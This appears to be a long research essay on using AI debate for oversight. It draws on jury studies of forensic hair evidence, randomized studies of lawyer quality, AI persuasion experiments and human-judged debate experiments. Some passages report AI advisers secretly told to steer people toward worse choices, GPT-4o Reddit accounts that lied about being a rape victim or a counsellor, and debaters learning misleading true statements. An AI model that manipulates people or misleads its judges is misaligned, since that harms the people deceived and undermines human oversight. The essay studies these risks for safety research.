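| Help for jurors | Problem with the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientifically informed cross-examination | No control group | Jurors recognised the problem |
| Scientifically informed cross-examination | Study didn't measure what it claimed to | No improvement |
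| Scientifically informed cross-examination | Unreliable psychological test | No improvement |
| Opposing expert | Flawed study | Jurors doubted both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Flawed study | Jurors became more discerning |

The visual demonstration showed jurors each flaw and why it undermined the other expert's conclusion, so they could follow the criticism themselves instead of having to choose which expert to trust.

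In another experiment, 155 mock jurors decided a sexual assault case in which either a defence expert or the judge's instructions countered the prosecution's invalid hair comparison testimony. The defence expert led to more not-guilty verdicts, while the instructions had no effect. The researchers concluded that the expert had taught jurors about the limits of hair comparison. That may be right, but the verdicts alone can't prove it, because all the hair testimony was invalid and jurors who simply became suspicious of experts would also have acquitted more often.

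At two murder trials in Chicago in the 1980s, defence experts disputed the prosecution's hair comparisons, but the juries still convicted innocent men. These two cases can't show how often such experts succeed, because cases in which a defence expert won an acquittal wouldn't appear among exonerations.

### What carries over to AI debaters

Examiners in the hair cases used familiar human methods. They exaggerated, cited their own experience and used vague phrases that sounded stronger than they were. Reviewers with written definitions could find the exaggerations in old transcripts. Courts still went wrong for decades because neither side knew how common the features of a hair were. A defence lawyer as clever as the examiner would still have lacked that information.

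The same could happen in an AI debate. Two debaters that share a neural network may also share its false beliefs and gaps in knowledge, and then neither would correct the other. Debaters would also face the pressure to win that seems to have encouraged examiners to exaggerate. They could learn to make true but misleading statements like "the hairs are consistent".

General suspicion may do more harm in a debate than in a trial. Jurors who distrust both experts can turn to the other evidence, and in a criminal case they should acquit if they are still unsure. A judge who distrusts both debaters still has to pick a winner, and may choose the answer that seemed right before the debate. The success of the visual demonstration suggests that debaters should have to break their criticisms into steps that the judge can check, which was the intent of the original debate proposal.

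The hair cases also differ from debate in other ways. Most of the defendants in Garrett and Neufeld's cases had no expert, whereas debate always supplies an opponent of similar ability. If that opponent knew that nobody had measured how common the hair features were, it could press that point until the other side admitted it. Under the proposal's strict rule, a debater who had claimed a match would then lose. Jurors had no such rule and could still give the hair some weight.

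Unlike AI debaters in training, the hair examiners had no systematic way to search for the wording that would most mislead jurors. Many learned their phrases from the FBI, which trained several hundred state and local examiners.

The hair cases came to light because DNA tests could show whether a hair came from the defendant without relying on the examiner's judgment. The Department of Justice now says microscopic comparison cannot identify a person, and its examiners send apparent matches for DNA analysis. Some of the questions people would most want superhuman debaters to answer may have no equivalent test.

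## How much a better lawyer changes the result

Opposing lawyers, like opposing expert witnesses, often differ in skill, and researchers have measured how much this affects the result. If better lawyers win mainly by persuading jurors, that would be a reason to worry about AI debaters who are more persuasive than any lawyer. But lawyers also investigate, negotiate and advise their clients, any of which could change the result.

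### Why a lawyer's record can mislead

A lawyer who wins nine cases in ten may be brilliant, or may accept only cases that are easy to win. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) explains that clients look for the best lawyer they can afford while lawyers look for the strongest cases, so a good record partly reflects how clients and lawyers chose each other. The bias can also make good lawyers look worse than they are, as when a prosecutor's office gives its weakest cases to its best prosecutors, who then lose more often than their colleagues.

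Chesterman (2020) ran into this problem when studying Singapore's Supreme Court in *Do Better Lawyers Win More Often?* Larger and better-resourced firms tended to win more often, as in earlier research, and the government's legal service performed like the largest firm of all. Yet more experienced lawyers sometimes won less often, perhaps because they took on harder cases. Chesterman suggests looking at appeals, where a new lawyer argues essentially the same case, to see whether losers who hire a better lawyer do better the second time. This comparison helps, but litigants may be more willing to pay for a better lawyer when they have a good chance of winning.

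Random assignment solves the problem because, over many cases, it gives every lawyer a similar mixture of strong and weak ones. Differences in results that are too large to be luck must then come from the lawyers. Abrams and Yoon compare this to a baseball season, over which all hitters face much the same range of pitchers.

### Differences between individual lawyers

Abrams and Yoon studied the public defender's office that serves Las Vegas, where salaried lawyers represent defendants too poor to hire their own. Team leaders assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, and the court filled those dates with cases as they arrived, so nobody matched lawyers to defendants. The data covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005.

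Of the defendants, 39 per cent went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. Part of that gap is luck, because with an average of 156 cases each, even equally able lawyers would differ by about 10 points between those percentiles. Luck and ability vary independently, so their gaps don't simply add up, and removing the luck would leave roughly 10 points rather than 4. In their own test, Abrams and Yoon found a chance of less than one in a thousand of seeing so much variation among equally able lawyers. Their figures for sentence length are less dependable, because they give the gap as 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results.

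Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, corrected for luck more thoroughly. They studied Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county's court appointed private lawyers to misdemeanour cases from a rotating alphabetical list known as "the wheel". The final sample had 180 lawyers and 20,895 charges filed between 2013 and 2022.

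The researchers measured how often each lawyer got charges dismissed, counting acquittals as dismissals. They adjusted for the type of charge, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. To estimate a lawyer's ability in any one month, they used only results from other months, so that a lucky month couldn't count as evidence of skill. They moved each estimate towards the average, and furthest for lawyers with few cases, whose results depend most on luck.

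About 53 per cent of charges ended in dismissal. A one-standard-deviation increase in lawyer quality, roughly the step from an average lawyer to one better than five in six colleagues, raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points. Going from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised it by 6 points. A one-standard-deviation increase also reduced the chance of a jail sentence, which averaged 33 per cent, by a little under one percentage point.

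The two studies had different findings about which lawyers get better results. In Las Vegas, ten more years in the office was associated with sentences 17 per cent shorter, and the rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. In Travis County, the better lawyers were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. They also had slightly less experience, perhaps because the experienced lawyers who still accept court appointments are not typical of experienced lawyers in general. Race, experience and schooling together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in quality there. Researchers can establish that some lawyers get better results without knowing what those lawyers do differently.

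### Differences between public defenders and appointed lawyers

Other studies compare two groups of lawyers who represent poor defendants. In federal courts, these are salaried public defenders and private lawyers whom the government pays by the hour. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) uses data from 1997 to 2001. Courts were supposed to divide the cases at random. To check this, Iyengar tested whether a defendant's age, race, alleged offence and other characteristics predicted which kind of lawyer he or she got, and discarded each district's data for any year in which they did. This left about 50,000 cases from 51 districts. Clients of the private lawyers were more likely to be convicted, and their expected sentences were nearly eight months longer.

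*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found larger effects in Philadelphia murder cases. Since April 1993, a clerk had kept a log of murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. The study followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Anderson had once worked for the organisation that employs the public defenders, but the clerk's log left little room for favouritism in the choice of cases.

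Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because of a conflict of interest or because they had found the money to hire one. The researchers recorded who represented each defendant at a later hearing, the formal arraignment. By then, only 59 per cent of those first assigned a public defender still had one, and 16 per cent of those first assigned a private lawyer had moved to a public defender. These switches were not random, so comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with could mistake differences between the defendants or their cases for the effect of the lawyer. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared them by their first assignment, which was random, and then scaled up the difference to allow for the switching.

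For example, 26.2 per cent of defendants first assigned a private lawyer received life sentences, compared with 19.5 per cent of those first assigned a public defender, a difference of 6.7 points. But the first assignment changed whether the defendant had a public defender in only about 44 per cent of cases. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points for the defendants whose lawyer it changed. The table gives the researchers' preferred estimates, which also adjust for the charges and the defendants' backgrounds.

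| Outcome | Average for those first assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No significant change |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% cut) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% cut) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (a 24% cut) |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

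The result for life sentences is much firmer than the one for murder convictions. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions was only 5 points, which could easily be chance. Even the adjusted figure is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Anderson and Heaton also ran the kind of analysis earlier researchers had used, which adjusts for recorded differences between defendants but ignores the random assignment. With this method, they found no effect on murder convictions and less than a third of the effect on life sentences that they had found using the random assignment. This may help explain why older studies of defence lawyers so often contradicted each other.

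### What lawyers do before a trial

Little of this work takes place in front of a jury. The Las Vegas public defender told Abrams and Yoon that far fewer than 5 per cent of felony cases went to trial, so lawyers there had few chances to sway a jury by speaking well. Clients of more experienced lawyers were less likely to plead guilty to the original charge, as opposed to a reduced one, which suggests that these lawyers were better at bargaining or more willing to refuse a bad offer. Iyengar likewise traced most of the difference between federal lawyers to how well they negotiated guilty pleas and which cases they chose to take to trial.

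Mikdash and colleagues studied why good lawyers in Travis County helped Black defendants more than White ones. A lawyer in the top tenth raised the chance of dismissal before trial by about nine percentage points more for Black defendants, and also ended their cases sooner. The top lawyers did not file noticeably more motions for them or take more of their cases to trial. The extra benefit was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove, such as those that depend on the defendant's intent. The researchers think it may come from skill in dealing with prosecutors and is unlikely to come from judges or jurors. But this analysis addresses only the extra benefit to Black defendants, and the overall differences between lawyers could have another cause.

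Philadelphia is a better place to study courtroom persuasion, since most murder defendants there did not plead guilty. But the 20 judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed mostly pointed to preparation. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers earned nothing for extra preparation, and one said that "time with the client was highly overrated". They received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it didn't, plus up to $400 for each day in court.

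Public defenders spent some of that time winning the client's trust, which made it easier to convince a young defendant to accept a plea bargain when the evidence against him was strong. They were persuading someone whose interests they shared. Bargaining with a prosecutor is different again, because the prosecutor knows the law and can check the defence's claims against the file.

The figures for guilty pleas are consistent with public defenders also being better at trial, but don't prove it. Suppose each kind of lawyer has 100 clients, 80 of whom end up guilty of something. With appointed lawyers, 28 plead guilty and 52 of the other 72 are convicted, or 72 per cent. With public defenders, 49 plead guilty and 31 of the other 51 are convicted, or 61 per cent. Public defenders may have been better advocates, or they may have persuaded the clients with hopeless cases to plead guilty, leaving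 stronger cases for trial. Anderson and Heaton say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

One comparison suggests that the choice of lawyer did affect verdicts at trial. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. Twenty-five of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the others. The police and most of the witnesses would have been the same for both, though one defendant may have played a smaller part in the crime. An acquittal also doesn't show that the lawyer spoke well, because a lawyer who has found a good alibi witness can win with a dull speech.

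### Does courtroom skill change verdicts?

In *Slipping Away from Justice*, Shinall (2010) tried to separate the effect of courtroom skill, including rhetoric, tactics and knowledge of the law, from that of the strength of the case. Judges, jurors and opposing lawyers in 320 felony jury trials had rated each lawyer's skill from 1 to 7, and Shinall tested whether those ratings predicted a conviction. The data came from the same project that Eisenberg and colleagues used to compare judges with juries.

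Defence lawyers' skill had no significant effect, whoever rated it. Prosecutors' skill mattered only when the jurors rated it, and each extra point in the jurors' ratings raised the chance of conviction by about 30 percentage points. Shinall attributes this to the prosecution having to prove every element of the crime, which makes its mistakes more damaging. Shinall concluded that if poor defendants get worse results, the inequality arises during plea bargaining and not at trial.

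This is weaker evidence than the studies with random assignment, because Shinall had to estimate the strength of each case by counting witnesses, experts and exhibits. That measure is crude. Defendants who called more experts were more likely to be convicted, and Shinall suggests that defendants may need many experts only when the evidence against them is strong. Skilled lawyers may likewise have drawn the harder cases. They may also have settled the cases they could settle on good terms, which would make the trials in the sample unrepresentative of their work.

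As in the survey of federal jurors in Iowa, jurors may have given prosecutors high ratings because they already favoured that side. If prosecutors' skill were the real cause, judges and opposing lawyers should have noticed some of it, but their ratings predicted nothing. But if jurors were rating the side they favoured more highly, those who favoured acquittal should have given defence lawyers higher ratings, and Shinall found no such pattern. The ratings may reflect a mixture of real skill and hindsight.

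The result for defence lawyers doesn't show that their skill is useless, either. If the defence lawyer is one standard deviation better by the judges' ratings, Shinall's estimates are compatible with anything from a small rise in convictions to a fall of almost nine points. A study of 320 trials could easily miss an effect as large as the one in Travis County. In an earlier study, Linz, Penrod and McDonald had students rate the lawyers at 50 trials. The researchers also found no significant effect on verdicts, and thought that the small sample might be the reason.

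The best evidence that lawyers matter comes mostly from work outside the courtroom. Direct studies of jury trials are too weak to settle how much persuasion matters there.

### What this means for AI debate

All these studies measure the effect of a gap between opposing debaters who are both within the human range. When a defendant gets a better lawyer through a clerk's log, the prosecutor is, on average, no better or worse than in other cases. Self-play between equal copies of an AI system would shrink this gap. If both copies also had the same information and computing time, neither would have the advantages in money, staff and preparation that seem to have helped Philadelphia's public defenders.

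Using two equal copies of an AI as debaters would still not narrow the gap between the debaters and the judge. To learn about that gap from courts, researchers would have to improve the lawyers on both sides together and see whether verdicts became more or less accurate. None of these studies did that. They also measured dismissals, convictions and sentences without knowing who was guilty. A lawyer who gets more charges dismissed may be protecting innocent people or helping guilty people escape punishment, and a method for training honest AI systems has to distinguish the two.

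Some of what good lawyers do has no close equivalent in a debate. Debaters can't offer the judge a compromise. Under the original proposal, though, a debater that expects to lose can choose the same answer as its opponent, which is a little like pleading guilty. Investigation has a closer equivalent, because a stronger debater may win by finding a decisive fact that a weaker one would have missed, and a judge should welcome that.

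The modest effects in Travis County offer little reassurance about superhuman debaters. The gap in skill between such a debater and the best of the 180 Texas lawyers might be far larger than the gap between the best and worst of those lawyers. Most of the lawyers' results also probably didn't depend on persuading a jury.

The method of these studies may be more useful to AI researchers than the results. Researchers could give several trained debaters randomly chosen questions with known answers, and randomly assign which debater defends the false answer. If one debater won with false answers much more often than the others, against the same opponents and judges, it would have some advantage in misleading people. The researchers would know this even if they found nothing unusual in its transcripts, just as Mikdash and colleagues could identify better lawyers even though credentials explained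 almost none of the difference between them.

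## Why AI systems now out-persuade expert humans

Lawyers influence results in so many ways that researchers can't tell from court records how much persuasion alone achieves. Experiments with AI systems come closer to measuring it. A person states an opinion, talks to an AI instructed to change it, and then gives their opinion again.

In early experiments, AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that combined seven studies and found no significant difference between language models and humans. But results varied widely across the studies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of the variation to the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.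 In newer experiments, which put stronger models into live conversations, AI systems have been more persuasive than humans.

### Contests with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human.

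The AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no special training in persuasion. The researchers simply told them to argue by providing information.

The weakest of the human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers. Another 87 were the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

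| Persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row comes from a slightly different calculation, which puts AI's lead over the same debaters before coaching at 6.0 points.

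For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they became only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI systems. After the researchers adjusted for luck, much as Mikdash and colleagues did with Texas lawyers, the best person was still four points behind.

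Of the listeners who opposed the position at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Listeners talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Linch objects that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from a real donation.

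An AI that changes people's opinions doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. The 2026 paper also found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act, so for the donation experiment the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve.

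Most of the change wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

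### Why slowing the AI removed its lead

In the test described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to human length and speed, and those systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. The data are consistent with a lead of up to about 1.7 points for either side. Listeners took as many turns with the slower AI as with the fast one, so shorter conversations don't explain why the lead disappeared.

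The researchers think the fast AI won by fitting in more facts. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The fast AI averaged about 37 claims and the slow one about 12. Listeners also rated the slow AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. The slow AI's ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

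Claim density also predicted which persuaders did best. The researchers compared 13 groups, some human and some AI. Claim density, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far the groups moved opinion. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, whether the persuader was a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

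Still, these are only 13 averages, and the groups differed in other ways too. The debaters' own figures don't fully fit the theory. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to fewer than five. Yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they had some other advantage that made up for having fewer.

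The slower pace also made the AI seem more human, which may have made it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model, but some people believed their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and they were more persuaded. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade because they have to come up with reasons for what they already believe. Listeners in the British experiments may have guessed that a partner who wrote 300 words in under a second was a machine, and so resisted less.

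*Just the Facts* (2026) provided a better test of the role of facts by varying them separately, using an AI that argued people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the facts from its arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they instead told it to be brief, it wrote half as much and made 18 claims rather than 26, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. Facts therefore mattered a great deal, but dropping about a third of them did not detectably weaken the effect compared with the usual version. This is compatible with the other study, where the cut from 37 claims to 12 was proportionally much larger.

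It is unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with their data. The last explanation would worry a designer of debates most, because a debater can also make a long list of claims for a false answer.

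### What happens to the truth

The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (an R² of 0.75 rather than 0.89). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

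Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, so a shift of 13 points isn't necessarily a mistake. Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether AI persuasion favours the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. But arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for it.

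Listeners can also fail to notice what an AI is trying to achieve. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the results as published in September. Preferences for a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of people called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser, so some people evidently sensed a problem but most did not.

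None of these listeners had anyone to check the claims for them, whereas a debate judge would have the opposing debater. But the results show how much the judge would depend on that debater, because a judge who reads a false claim probably won't sense anything wrong with it until someone objects.

### Models trained to persuade

Most of these AI systems only followed instructions, whereas a debater in training would learn from its wins and losses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) also tested some training. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

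Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods from the psychology of persuasion, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual listener added less than half a point on average. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

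The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations produced no detectable gain. Using a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, worked better. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

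Using a reward model to choose replies resembles debate training on a small scale, since a program that imitates listeners selects the arguments. Claim density explains this method's success less well than it explains the effect of instructions. With the freely available models, the method added 1.15 claims to a conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points, so at that rate the additional claims would account for only about a third of a point. The reward model may have picked better arguments, or wording that works for reasons nobody would recognise, and the results fit either explanation.

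More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the freely available models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. Such an AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

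The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making more claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. That is mildly encouraging for debate, because an honest debater would lose little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, as long as it had enough facts to cite. A debater defending a false answer might run out of facts sooner. Costello and colleagues found something like this with conspiracy theories, where telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them.

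### Amplified or alien?

These findings suggest that AI systems amplify a human strategy of persuasion rather than use an alien one. People have always argued by citing facts, and AI systems cite more of them, faster. Their lead vanished at human speed, and approaches that depend on understanding a listener's psychology added little. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that even honest persuasion could become superhuman. An AI might be far better than people at finding actions that benefit both sides, and it would then only need to present the evidence. An AI can therefore be extraordinarily persuasive without exploiting any hidden weakness in its listeners.

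But the experiments were not well suited to finding an alien strategy. The researchers told the AI systems to argue with information, so it is unsurprising that they did. Choosing the best of 12 drafts is also a mild form of optimisation, because the model might have written any of those drafts anyway. A debater that learned from millions of debates could drift towards arguments that a model without that training would not produce. Extra claims don't explain all of the reward model's gain in the 2025 experiments, which is a small hint of this.

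The experiments also had no one arguing the other side. An opponent might have pointed out that several of the AI's 37 claims were false, or made 37 claims of its own. The experiments therefore can't show whether listeners would have resisted if someone had explained what the AI was doing. A general warning is a weaker form of help, and the evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little education offers some protection.

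A length limit, which Irving and colleagues built into the original debate proposal, would remove the advantage of writing more, but debaters could still be persuasive. At 55 words a message, AI systems with no training in persuasion still did as well as coached champions.

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Sceptics see little sign that AI systems are changing minds on a large scale, as they should be if they persuade so well. Tadepalli looks at the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for propaganda, none of the five operations had gained a real audience, and many had ChatGPT write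 replies to their own posts.

The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. Text messages are a closer comparison. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns whose chatbots can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

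Tadepalli concludes that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because volunteers have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is not enough to transform elections.

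The best experiment lasting longer than a single sitting supports the sceptics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved their support by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

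Subtle persuasion therefore had far less effect than open argument, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots already knew some hidden way of influencing people. But the subtle chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and may have had few chances to persuade. The advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study also hid their aims, and they had large effects on people who had come to them for advice about the decision they were trying to influence.

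Linch accepts that AI systems win in the laboratory, but gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere. Linch's best guess is that AI systems are, in general, more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. This estimate covers many skills besides arguing a case, such as building relationships, holding the public's attention and inventing ideologies, so it is compatible with AI systems being better than champions at a 14-minute argument.

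Linch also describes a case where AI persuasion did work in public. Researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to change it. Its accounts were more persuasive than 98 per cent of the forum's human users. The AI accounts also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The people they persuaded had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention first.

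### A judge who is paid to read

Most of the sceptics' reasons don't apply to a debate judge, who is more like a paid survey participant than a voter who gets a text message. Voters can ignore the message, but a judge's job is to read the whole exchange. Judges would usually have no strong view on the question, and on the hardest questions they would know very little about the subject. In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

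The listeners were giving opinions and had no reason to get anything right, whereas a debate judge could earn more for correct verdicts, take notes and have as much time as the question needs. It isn't clear how much this would help, because real judges take their work seriously too, and a frivolous motion and a pair of loaded dice still influenced them in the anchoring experiments.

Tomaino found that people resisted an AI less only when they could have argued with it and chose not to. When they read a message they couldn't answer, believing it came from an AI did not make it more persuasive. A judge who only reads a debate can't answer either. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Keeping the judge out of the conversation might therefore weaken persuasion, but it would also stop the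 judge from asking about claims that seem doubtful.

The effects faded over months as listeners drifted back towards their old opinions. This doesn't protect a judge, because the judge names the winner as soon as the debate ends and training rewards whatever won.

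## How human judges fare in debates, with and without rhetorical tricks

Unlike those persuasion experiments, debate experiments include an opponent. They also use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges answer correctly.

### One adviser or two

To see what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single consultant who argues for one of two possible answers. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If a judge believed every consultant, 50 per cent of the judge's decisions would be right, so a higher score means that the judge rejected some of the wrong answers.

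Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, which can reward answers that merely sound true. But a real assistant isn't usually wrong half the time. If it were right on 90 per cent of questions, a person who simply trusted it would be more accurate than the judges in any of the debate experiments below. When debate beats consultancy, this shows that an opponent helps people deal with an adviser who may be lying, but not that a debate is better than a single answer from a mostly honest AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark.

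### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question came with an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look through the story and this material. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

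The writers in that experiment couldn't respond to each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the quotations and the story were right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could be due to chance.

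These judges could search the story, so they needed the debaters less. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges. Their debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They were right after 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

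When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges 78 per cent accurate in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. Judges were wrong 13 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 40 per cent when human consultants did.

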